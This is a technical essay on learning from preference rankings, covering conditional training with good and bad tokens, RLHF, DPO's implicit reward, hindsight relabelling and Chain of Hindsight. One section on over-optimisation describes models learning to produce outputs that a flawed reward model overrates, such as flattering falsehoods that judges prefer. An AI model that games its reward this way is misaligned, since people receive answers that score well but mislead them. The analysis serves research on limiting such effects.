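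Raising $K$ gives a better target only if the judge ranks the top responses reliably. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-$N$ sampling with an imperfect reward model achieves the best attainable win rate, up to constants, if $N$ is well chosen, but that a very large $N$ favours responses that the reward model overrates. Labelling only the best response in a very long ranking as good would presumably cause the same problem.

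### Noisy judgements

Real judges make mistakes and disagree, which pulls $w$ towards one half. The average of $w$ over the source is always one half, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The good-conditioned model's win rate is the average of $w$ over its own responses:

$$\sum_y 2\,q(y \mid x)\,w(y \mid x)^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = \frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}_q(w)$$

Zhang and Ranganath prove this for fine-tuning on preferred responses. When there are many prompts, the formula uses the variance averaged over them. With a perfect judge, $w$ is uniform with variance 1/12, so the formula again gives a win rate of 2/3. If the judge cannot tell the responses apart, the variance is zero and the win rate stays at 50%.

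The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For a rough estimate of how much this noise lowers the win rate, suppose that each labeller independently picks the wrong response with probability $e$, whatever the pair. Then $w = e + (1-2e)u$, and the variance is multiplied by $(1-2e)^2$, which equals twice the agreement rate minus one, or 0.46. The win rate falls from 66.7% to 57.7% when similar labellers judge it, or to 61.3% with an error-free judge. Labellers probably make more of their mistakes on closely matched answers, where mistakes lower the win rate less. If they chose at random in close pairs and always agreed on the others, the same 73% agreement would allow a win rate of nearly 60% by their own judgement.

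A more general result explains why variance matters. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses training on successful attempts only, for any definition of success. He proves that three quantities are equal:

- the relative improvement in the success rate (exactly so when there is a single choice, such as a whole response);
- the chi-squared divergence between the new distribution and the old, which is the average of $(p/q - 1)^2$ over the source;
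- the variance of the options' success rates divided by the square of their mean.

For preference pairs, let success mean beating a random rival. The mean success rate is then 1/2, so all three quantities equal $4\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$. Improving the success rate by this proportion raises it from 1/2 to $1/2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$, so Zhang and Ranganath's theorem is a special case of Russo's identity.

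Exact conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate. When it fails, it hardly changes the model, and a developer can detect this without new labels by comparing the model's probabilities before and after conditioning. In Russo's example, the source chooses equally often between two options with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%. Conditioning on success raises the better option's share to only 50.5%, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, or 1% of the possible gain.

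Comparisons can do better here than separate success labels. If a judge could reliably rank Russo's two options, the better one would have $w = 0.75$ and its share would rise to 75%. However, few judges could reliably detect such a small difference.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a source writes only three responses to some prompt: A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. C is the best and A is the worst. The judge makes no mistakes, and when both draws are identical, each copy has an even chance of getting the good token.

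Response A never beats B or C and gets half credit when paired with itself, so $w_A = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Response B beats A and gets half credit against itself, so $w_B = 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65$. Similarly, $w_C = 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$. Multiplying each source probability by $2w$ gives the distribution after the good token, and multiplying by $2(1-w)$ gives the distribution after the bad token.

The table includes the RLHF optimum for comparison, using the source as the reference model and rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. These rewards are an extra assumption, because a perfect ranking contains only the order. Win rates count a tie as half a win.

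| Distribution | A | B | C | Win rate against the source | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% | 0 |
| Good token, pairs | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 64% | 0.14 |
| Bad token, pairs | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 36% | 0.16 |
| Good token, best of four | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 77% | 0.56 |
| RLHF, $\beta = 1$ | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 71% | 0.32 |
| RLHF, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 84% | 0.92 |

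With pairs, conditioning on the good token halves the share of the worst response. But B is still more common than C, because B started out more common and one round of pairs isn't enough to reverse that. RLHF makes C the most common response at both settings, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it makes B rarer than it was in the source.

The figures for pairs are a little below the 67% and 0.19 nats of the general case because two draws from this source are identical 38% of the time, and the judge has no basis for preferring one identical draw over the other. The variance formula accounts for this. With $\mathrm{Var}(w) = 0.07$, it gives $0.5 + 2 \times 0.07 = 0.64$.

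### No response more than doubles

Since $w$ is a probability, $2w$ cannot exceed 2, so one round of training on pairs can at most double a response's probability. C could rise from 20% to no more than 40%, even if the judge never gave it a bad token. An excellent answer that the source produces once in a thousand attempts will appear at most once in five hundred. This limit is the case $m = 1$, $N = 2$ of the ratio in *PrefPI*.

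RLHF has no fixed limit of this kind. Its factor is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and the developer can raise it by lowering $\beta$. If the same one-in-a-thousand answer has a reward 1 higher than every other response, the RLHF optimum produces it 0.3% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 96% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that removing the penalty would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response. They consider this collapse a flaw in the plain reinforcement learning objective, because a language model should keep some variety even if one response is the best.

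Zhang and Ranganath likewise point out that the RLHF objective can approach the highest possible win rate as the penalty goes to zero, whereas fine-tuning on preferred responses generally cannot. In the example, a model reaches the highest possible win rate, 90%, by always writing C.

In practice the gap can be much smaller. Zhang and Ranganath compared the methods using Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and used one judge model both to label the pairs and to score the results. On conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, fine-tuning on preferred responses achieved about the win rate that the variance formula predicts, but RLHF fell far short of its theoretical optimum. Across that dataset and a second one from Anthropic, no RLHF setting beat the starting model more than about 70% of the time, even with a penalty close to zero. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising the objective,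 because replacing the learned reward model with a perfect judge didn't help. Fine-tuning on preferred responses can therefore compete with RLHF despite having a much lower theoretical optimum, because training actually reaches that optimum.

The factor-of-2 limit also restricts the effect of bad judgements, since it applies to groups of responses as well as single ones. If 1% of the source's answers contain a flattering falsehood that judges always prefer, at most 2% of the good-conditioned model's answers will contain it, whereas RLHF with a weak penalty could put it in most answers. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a design called a quantilizer for much the same reason. Instead of always taking the top option, it chooses at random from the top fraction of its options, weighted by a base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives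 a closed form that divides the base probability of each option in the top fraction by the size of that fraction. A good token with a fixed threshold teaches the same distribution, and when the fraction is one half, the maximum factor is also 2.

After one round of training on pairs, conditioning on the good token can at most double a response's probability relative to the distribution the pairs were sampled from. Best-of-$K$ labels raise the maximum factor from two to $K$. A second round of sampling, or using both tokens during generation, can exceed these limits.

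### Inexact training and outputs from other models

An exact fit is a strong assumption, because the control tokens carry little information compared with the text. A model that ignored them and imitated the source would have an average loss only 0.19 nats per response higher than the ideal model's. This gap equals the KL divergence given earlier, and for a 200-token response it is about 0.001 nats per token.

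Russo gives a bound for an imperfect fit. If the loss on successful responses is $\Delta$ nats per response above the minimum, the success rate differs from the ideal by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$. This form holds for text generation, where chance plays no part after the model has chosen a token. An excess of 0.02 nats could lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, and an excess of about 0.056 nats could cancel the whole gain from 50% to 66.7%. These are worst cases, and errors unrelated to quality would lower it much less.

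Most datasets also contain only a few responses to each prompt, far too few to estimate $w$ for any single prompt. The model has to learn what good responses have in common across many prompts, and no formula here guarantees that it will learn the right thing.

The win rate of 2/3 is against the source of the ranked outputs, which may not be the model being trained. If the outputs came from a stronger model, conditional training also teaches the trained model to imitate it, and the trained model may improve by much more than the formula implies. If they came from a weaker model, the trained model could end up worse than before training, even when conditioned on the good token. In RLHF, the optimum stays anchored to the reference model regardless of which outputs were used to train the reward model.

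Matters change further when each pair contains one response from source $q_1$ and one from source $q_2$. Let $w_2(y)$ be the chance that $y$ beats a draw from $q_2$, and $w_1(y)$ the chance that it beats a draw from $q_1$. Counting the ways in which $y$ can end up with the good token gives

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = q_1(y \mid x)\,w_2(y \mid x) + q_2(y \mid x)\,w_1(y \mid x)$$

The factor of two still applies, but relative to the average of the two sources. A reported win rate now also depends on the opponent. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) therefore explicitly includes the opponent in its definition of win rate. The usual comparison with an ordinary response from the same model is the special case in which both sources are that model.

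When one of the two models writes better responses than the other, the good token partly indicates which model wrote the response. If one model wins 90% of the pairs, it wrote 90% of the good records, and the good-conditioned model will imitate it that often, including any stylistic habits unrelated to quality. In the extreme case, the recipe of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the larger of two Qwen models always wins. Conditional training on those pairs would only teach the model to imitate the larger Qwen model after the good token and the smaller one after the bad token, as with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *OpenChat*.

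## Whether a separate reward model is still needed

The argument for dropping the reward model has four steps:

1. Rankings already show which outputs are good.
2. Next-token training can teach a model what separates the good outputs from the bad ones.
3. Asking for a good output then does the job that reinforcement learning does in RLHF.
4. So nobody needs to train a network to score outputs.

Assigning the good and bad tokens directly from human rankings works only for outputs that people have ranked, whereas RLHF relies on its reward model to score unranked responses.

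Where labels already exist, a reward model may add nothing. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) compares two ways of training a value model on the same preference data. The version trained on a reward model's scores had an accuracy of 0.64, and the version trained on fixed labels (+1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one) had an accuracy of 0.67.

A model can in principle learn all the information in preference labels through next-token training, though in a real training run it may learn only part of it. Prompting with the good token also replaces only a limited amount of optimisation, because after one round of training on pairs it can at most double a response's probability relative to the distribution the pairs were sampled from.

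A developer therefore doesn't need a separate reward model if they have enough ranked outputs, want only a modest improvement and never have to judge anything new, although even then the trained model contains a scorer.

### The score inside the trained model

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a response after the good token and after the bad token. Dividing one by the other cancels the source distribution, which leaves

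$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{good})}{p(y \mid x, \text{bad})} = \log \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x, y)} - \log \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}$$

The left side is something the model can compute. A program runs the model over the same response twice, once after each token, and subtracts the total log-probabilities. The result is the log-odds that the response is good, minus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Under the pair rule this term is zero, so the score is $\log \frac{w}{1-w}$, where $w$ is the response's chance of beating a random rival. For the three responses in the earlier example:

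| Response | $w$ | Probability after good | Probability after bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.10 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 2.20 |

C has the highest score, although B is more probable after the good token. That probability is therefore a poor measure of quality by itself, and a developer who wants to grade responses also needs their probability after the bad token.

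If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this score puts responses in the same order as the true reward, because a higher reward improves a response's chances against every rival. But the scale is different. B and C are 1.58 apart, and a reward model with that gap would predict that C beats B 83% of the time, whereas in the example C always wins. The score reflects a response's average result against all rivals, including copies of itself, so it understates how reliably one response beats another.

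In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) used models with control codes as classifiers in this way. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on labelled text, such as positive and negative film reviews, and applied Bayes' rule to classify new text. With two classes, the probability of a class is the logistic function of the score above, adjusted for how common each class is.

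They made two changes to the basic recipe. One was to divide each log-probability by the length of the text and multiply it by a learned constant. Without a correction like this, small errors add up over a long response. If the model's estimates are off by 0.01 nats per token in the same direction, the score of a 200-token response shifts by 2, which is more than the gap between B and C.

The other change was to add a classification loss:

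$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\log p(c \mid y)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary conditional training. Mixing in the classification loss improved accuracy on film reviews and two language inference tasks, but made the models worse at predicting text. On the task where people checked the outputs, 75.3% matched the requested label after ordinary conditional training, and between 79.0% and 81.8% did after mixed training. So the score that conditional training produces as a by-product is usable, but a model trained to classify gives a better one.

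A test in Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, gives evidence for the same conclusion. A conditionally trained model was better at identifying which of two dialogues people had preferred than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning, but worse than one trained with RLHF.

The built-in score has an advantage over an ordinary reward model on unfinished responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. Such a model could fit its training data perfectly while scoring every partial response at zero. The ratio between the good and bad probabilities, however, gives the odds at every token that a response from the source that begins this way will be given the good token, again up to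 a constant for the prompt. Rashid and colleagues get something similar from a reward model by training it on partial responses, each labelled with the outcome of the full response.

### Comparison with DPO's implicit reward

A model trained with DPO can also be used to score responses, through what is called its implicit reward. Like the score from good and bad tokens, this reward compares two log-probabilities of the same response. DPO gets them from the trained model and a frozen reference model, while conditional training gets them from one model with two different tokens.

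A bigger difference is that DPO trains its score directly. Its loss is a classification loss on preference pairs, much like the term that Krause and colleagues added. If the judge never makes a mistake, this loss keeps falling as the winner's score moves further from the loser's, so no finite gap minimizes it. In the three-response example, conditional training has finite targets, which are the scores in the table.

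Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO's implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so in principle nothing is lost by leaving out a separate reward model. In practice, the two generalise differently. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both on the same preference data, starting from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They were about equally accurate on new examples from the same dataset. On other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most.

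*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap to wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which largely captures meaning, while an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the response's specific tokens. In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both methods separated the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the separate reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one way to agree had apparently lowered the probability of the others. However, the implicit reward did as well as the separate model, or better, when the subject changed from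 general chat to mathematics or code.

The score from good and bad tokens also depends on token probabilities, so it probably shares some of this weakness, though Razin and colleagues didn't test it. The effect may be milder, because training on "I agree" after the good token and "I disagree" after the bad token makes a paraphrase less likely after both tokens, and the two changes partly cancel.

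Another of their results bears on whether asking for a good output can replace optimisation. They trained an implicit reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. On new networks, it picked the correct route over an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but it couldn't generate a single correct route. A language model can therefore score responses accurately and still be unable to generate high-scoring ones.

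A developer who wants a better scorer without a second network could put the control token after the response in some training records. The model would then learn to predict the label from the response, which would make it a form of reward model. Razin and colleagues found that scorers of this type behave like separate reward models. The scorers they studied use the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked if a response is good.

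### What a separate scorer still adds

Rankings provide labels only for the outputs that were ranked. A reward model can also label unranked outputs, including single answers. Hu and colleagues needed this because part of their training set came from ordinary instruction data with one answer per prompt.

A scorer can also judge new outputs as the model changes. After a round of training, many of the old comparisons concern mistakes the model no longer makes, and they can't show which of its new answers are better, so a person or a scorer has to judge those.

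Lin and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters using DPO, then repeatedly sampled new responses, labelled them with either the model's own score (DPO's implicit reward) or a separate reward model, and trained again. After the initial DPO training, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 10.09%. Two more rounds raised it to 11.13% with the implicit reward and to 13.86% with the separate reward model, so self-scoring achieved little more than a quarter of the gain from the separate model. The experiment didn't include the score from good and bad tokens, which might do better or worse.

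Separate reward models are also reusable. Rashid and colleagues point out that a reward model can be smaller than the language model it guides and can guide any number of language models. A control token works only in the model that learned it, so a developer who switches to a new base model has to repeat the conditional training.

### Where the labels came from

Some studies of conditional training took their labels directly from people's comparisons. Examples are the conditional baselines of Liu and colleagues and of Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, a paper on learning from separate good and bad examples. Other studies made the labels with a scorer, which was a classifier, a set of rules or a trained reward model.

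| Study | Source of the labels | Does a scorer judge new outputs during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Human comparisons of answers, summaries and dialogues | No |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, conditional baseline | Three existing preference datasets | No |
| Korbak and colleagues | A toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a Python style checker | No |
| Hu and colleagues | A reward model trained on human comparisons | No |
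| *Quark*, toxicity and sentiment tasks | Google's Perspective API for toxicity; a sentiment classifier | Yes, in every round |

Only the studies in the first two rows test learning from preferences without a scorer. Hu and colleagues still needed a reward model, so their method replaces only PPO. *Quark* also replaces PPO but keeps a scorer running throughout. Korbak and colleagues needed no preference data of their own, but their toxicity classifier had learned from labelled comments and served as a reward model. They define conditional training in terms of scores "given by a reward model". These results are good evidence that a developer can do without PPO, but not that the reward model is unnecessary.

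Ethayarajh and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping PPO's clipped loss and dropping the reward model. They trained on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for each preferred response and −1 for each rejected one. This matched DPO on six of the seven models they tried and did worse only on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. Offline training evidently does not require learned scores. Conditional training used the same good and bad labels and did less well, which suggests that the loss matters more than whether the labels first pass through a reward model.

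### Exploiting the reward model's mistakes

A reward model is wrong about some outputs, and PPO favours whatever scores highly, including outputs the model overrates. This leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the real quality of the outputs levels off or falls.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and a weaker proxy for the language model to optimise. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

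$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on such things as the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then declines. A KL penalty raised the proxy score that the model could reach at a given distance from the reference, but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the analysis to the amount of preference data behind the proxy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and their formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results.

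*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes two common explanations for overoptimization. One is that PPO keeps producing outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model may give poor ones a high score. The other is that the reward model has learned cues, such as length, that correlate with quality in the data but don't cause it.

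Conditional training on fixed human labels avoids the first problem because there is no scorer for the model to learn to fool. Even when the labels come from an imperfect classifier, the model trains on each mistake only as often as it occurs in the data. Suppose that 10% of the source's outputs pass a filter, and a fifth of those are bad outputs that the filter missed. An ideal good-conditioned model would produce such outputs 20% of the time, which is ten times as often as the source does. But a model trained using PPO with a weak penalty could learn to produce almost nothing except one kind of bad output that always passes.

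Misleading cues remain a problem. If labellers prefer long answers or reward confident falsehoods, the good token will partly stand for those traits. Automatic labels can also mislead, as when a Python style checker approves neatly formatted code that gives the wrong answer. Korbak and colleagues used the same scorers to label the training data and to grade the finished models, so the grades could not reveal the scorers' mistakes.

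Dropping the separate reward model does not by itself prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. As the models moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell, much as in RLHF. With a weak KL constraint, performance peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model was the most prone to this, and weaker models relied more on length.

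Part of the cause is DPO's loss, which controls the difference between two responses but not their total probability. The paper gives an example with three possible responses, where one judgement ranks the first above the second and another ranks the second above the first. DPO's loss is lowest whenever these two responses are equally likely relative to the reference. A model can achieve this by writing each of them half the time, but also by always writing the third response, which nobody has judged.

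Conditional training on the same data gives each of the two responses one good label and one bad label. After either token, cross-entropy is lowest only when the model gives each of these responses half the probability and the third response none. Real models always give some probability to text outside their training data, but this loss doesn't reward increasing it.

That protection weakens when a developer asks for more than the data contains, as Hu and colleagues did when they requested a higher score than most of their samples had. If the reward model favoured some irrelevant feature, extrapolating its scores could exaggerate that feature too.

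## Hindsight methods and feedback in words

Conditional training can learn from bad answers because each label describes what the model wrote. Hindsight relabelling extends this idea to instructions. After the model produces an output, the developer rewrites the instruction or label so that the output correctly follows it. The best-known version comes from robotics. Later methods adapted it to language models, using whole sentences or a second answer instead of the token used in conditional training.

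### Hindsight Experience Replay

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, explain the idea with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good demonstration of how to score with the net there.

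To use such demonstrations, the agent has to take its goal as an input. After each run, the algorithm stores every step twice, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and once with a goal the run reached, and calculates the reward for each copy. This is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. The method also needs a rule that maps each outcome to a goal it satisfies.

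In a toy task, the agent flips bits one at a time to match a target string and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds. With more than 40 bits, it will practically never succeed by chance. Deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, could solve the task with up to 13 bits, or up to 50 when goals were relabelled. On a simulated robot arm, another standard algorithm failed at pushing a box, sliding a puck and placing an object in the air, but with relabelling it learned all three almost perfectly. But performance fell when the algorithm used more than eight substitute goals for each real one, because too little of the training data concerned the real goals.

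A missed shot is useful because positions are related to one another, so learning to hit a spot just right of the net also helps with hitting the net. Good and bad labels lack this structure, because there are many ways to get a question wrong and a model can learn little about the right answer from one wrong one. How much a language model gains from relabelled failures therefore has to be tested.

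### Hindsight Instruction Relabeling

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, tested this on reasoning problems with known answers. Their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, repeats three steps:

1. Give the model a batch of questions with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and sample its answers.
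2. Check each final answer with a script. If it is wrong, change the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
3. Train the model on the answers with their corrected instructions, then sample again from the updated model.

With only two possible instructions, this amounts to conditional training with sentences as the control tokens, repeated over several rounds. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using finer instructions with a reward model, such as asking for an answer that ranks at about 75% in the training data.

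Their loss has more parts than the one for conditional training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}$$

The supervised part is the usual cross-entropy. The contrastive part compares each answer $o_i$ in a batch of $n$ with every question $q_k$ and instruction $p_k$ in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi(o_i \mid q_i, p_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid q_k, p_k)}$$

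The contrastive term is low when each answer is much more probable after its own question and instruction than after the others, which discourages the model from giving the same answer to every instruction. The entropy term rewards varied outputs, so that sampling keeps producing new answers. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.001. They also cut answers at random points, chose an instruction to fit the rest of each answer and trained the model to write it.

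They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-large, a Google language model, separately on each of 12 BigBench reasoning tasks. Average accuracy rose from 26.8% before training to 67.7% after. Final-Answer RL, which trains only on the correct samples, averaged 56.2%, and PPO averaged 34.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, which requires more information than whether an answer is right or wrong, averaged 64.1%.

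The comparison with PPO is weak evidence, because the PPO runs updated only two of the model's layers and improved little on the untrained model. Final-Answer RL is a better baseline because it used the same code and settings and differed only in discarding wrong answers. It scored 11.5 points lower, which suggests that training on relabelled failures helped. But nearly three quarters of that gap came from three tasks: tracking five shuffled objects, tracking seven, and naming geometric shapes. On five of the other tasks, the two methods scored within three points of each other.

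The results also depended heavily on the entropy term and on label smoothing, a technique that stops the model from putting all its probability on the target token. On a logic task with three objects, the full method reached 91.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 48.3% without the entropy term and to 23.3% without label smoothing, below the untrained model's 33.3%. These results are therefore limited evidence for conditional training with the plain cross-entropy loss.

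### A bad and a good answer in one sequence

Chain of Hindsight puts two answers to the same question into one training sequence, whereas conditional training and Hindsight Instruction Relabeling use one answer per training record. The simplest sequence is the question, the word "Bad", the worse answer, the word "Good" and the better answer. As the model learns to write the better answer, the worse one is in its context, so it can compare the two directly.

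Liu and colleagues built these sequences by filling in templates. Some templates use only short labels, while others are closer to natural language, such as "a good summary is" followed later by "a worse summary is", or "you are a helpful assistant" for dialogue. The good answer comes first in some templates and second in others.

The model trains with cross-entropy on the answers, and the loss leaves out the feedback words because training on them made generation worse. The paper is ambiguous about which answers the loss includes. Its formula includes every token that is not feedback, but in its description of training, the loss is averaged over the last answer in the sequence.

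Which answers count toward the loss matters because the prompt at use contains only the question and a positive cue such as "Good". If both answers count, every sequence that starts with the good answer trains the model for this situation, as conditional training does. If only the last answer counts, the model is never trained to write a good answer without a bad one before it.

The answers in a preference pair often resemble each other, so when both are in one sequence, the model can predict much of the later one by copying from the earlier one, without learning the task. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hid between 0% and 5% of the past tokens during training. They also mixed in ordinary pretraining text to preserve general language ability, and did the same for the methods they compared against. Training still takes more computing because the sequences are longer.

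Probability theory can show what the worse answer adds. Suppose that both answers come from the source distribution $q$. After seeing a worse answer $y_l$, a perfectly trained model writes $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid x, y_l \text{ is worse}) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, P(y \succ y_l \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\, P(y' \succ y_l \mid x)}$$

Averaging this over all the losing answers in the data gives $2\,q(y \mid x)\,w(y \mid x)$, the distribution that conditional training learns for the good token. With only the word "Good" in the prompt, Chain of Hindsight has the same target as conditional training. Any advantage must come from real models getting closer to that target, perhaps because direct comparisons make it easier to learn which differences matter.

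The target does change if the prompt also includes a bad answer. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the good token alone gives the best response, C, a probability of 36%. If the prompt also includes B as the worse answer, the probability of C rises to 57%. A developer could draw an ordinary answer from the source, label it bad and ask for a better one. If a perfect judge labelled the training data and no responses were repeated, the second answer would beat another answer from the source 75% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the good token alone. This method requires generating two answers, but it doesn't need a judge once the model is trained.

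In a similar test, Liu and colleagues asked models for a summary and then asked twice for an improved version, with the previous summary in the prompt. The Chain of Hindsight model's summaries got better each time, while the RLHF model did not improve on its first summary.

### Chain of Hindsight against conditional training and RLHF

Liu and colleagues used two open models in their main experiments, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and OPT. They trained the models on a mixture of three preference datasets: about 20,000 comparisons of answers from OpenAI's WebGPT project, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries.

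Seventy-five hired raters compared the results. They judged summaries of Reddit posts on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. The dialogues were existing conversations in which the researchers had replaced the assistant's turns with the model's own. The table averages over these criteria.

| Chain of Hindsight compared with | Task | Chain of Hindsight preferred | Tie | Other method preferred | Margin (points) |
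|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | Summaries | 44.0% | 27.9% | 28.2% | 15.8 |
| | Dialogue | 39.4% | 41.5% | 19.1% | 20.3 |
| Conditional training | Summaries | 42.3% | 28.2% | 29.6% | 12.7 |
| | Dialogue | 36.8% | 41.0% | 22.1% | 14.7 |
| RLHF | Summaries | 45.3% | 24.0% | 30.8% | 14.5 |
| | Dialogue | 36.9% | 39.8% | 23.4% | 13.5 |

Chain of Hindsight won every comparison, though ties were common. The raters compared conditional training and RLHF only with Chain of Hindsight, so the table gives only indirect evidence of how the two compare with each other. Conditional training lost to Chain of Hindsight by slightly less than RLHF did on summaries and by slightly more on dialogue, but these differences of one or two points are too small to rank the two methods indirectly.

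RLHF scored higher than conditional training on the automatic metrics for both tasks. The gap was small on summaries, which were scored with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. The dialogue metric was the earlier test of picking the preferred conversation, which measures how well a model judges dialogue more than how well it writes it. It seems reasonable to treat the two methods as about equal in this study.

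On summarization, small models trained with Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and the method did better only with larger models. This is likely because small models are poor at using information in their prompts, so including a worse answer there helps them less.

Another experiment removed the more descriptive templates and kept only binary labels. This version still beat RLHF on summaries, by 42.4% to 32.1%, a margin of 10.3 points compared with 14.5 for the version with descriptive templates. When raters compared the two versions of Chain of Hindsight directly, they called about three quarters of the comparisons ties and preferred the descriptive version only slightly more often, by 15.1% to 10.6% in the paper's table and 14.1% to 11.6% in its text.

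Raters did not compare the binary version with conditional training, so the lead over conditional training could come from showing two answers together, the varied wording, or both.

Liu and colleagues also compared their models with Koala, a chatbot fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Chain of Hindsight performed as well as Koala using only open preference data, which came from weaker models than ChatGPT. Conditional training and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data performed much worse than Koala.

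### Phrases as labels

Chain of Hindsight changed both the wording and the structure of the sequence. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, isolated the effect of wording. Their method, ALT, replaces *Quark*'s reward-band tokens with phrases, which range from "Lowest Toxicity" to "Maximum Toxicity" for toxicity and from "Excellent" to "Horrible" for summaries. ALT trains the model with cross-entropy on each answer given its phrase and the prompt, then samples new answers with the best phrase in front and repeats. The loss can also include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus.

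The phrases used in ALT worked better than the new tokens used in *Quark*. A pretrained model has already learned that "Excellent" is better than "Mediocre". On the toxicity task, the researchers sampled 25 continuations of each prompt from GPT-2 Large and recorded the highest toxicity score among them. These maximums averaged 0.148 for *Quark* and 0.082 for ALT. On summaries, with GPT-J as the base model, GPT-4 preferred ALT's output to PPO's 50% of the time and *Quark*'s output to PPO's 36% of the time.

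ALT's reported advantage over PPO on toxicity is harder to interpret. Abadal Lloret and colleagues put it at 62%, but they took PPO's score of 0.218 from earlier work. Google had since updated the Perspective API, which produces these scores. When they rescored the original *Quark* model with the newer version, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's score fell by the same proportion, ALT's advantage would be about 50%.

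On summarization, ALT matched PPO with about 19,000 training prompts instead of 116,000. However, it sampled 96 summaries for each prompt and trained on ten of them, so using fewer prompts did not necessarily reduce the amount of text generated.

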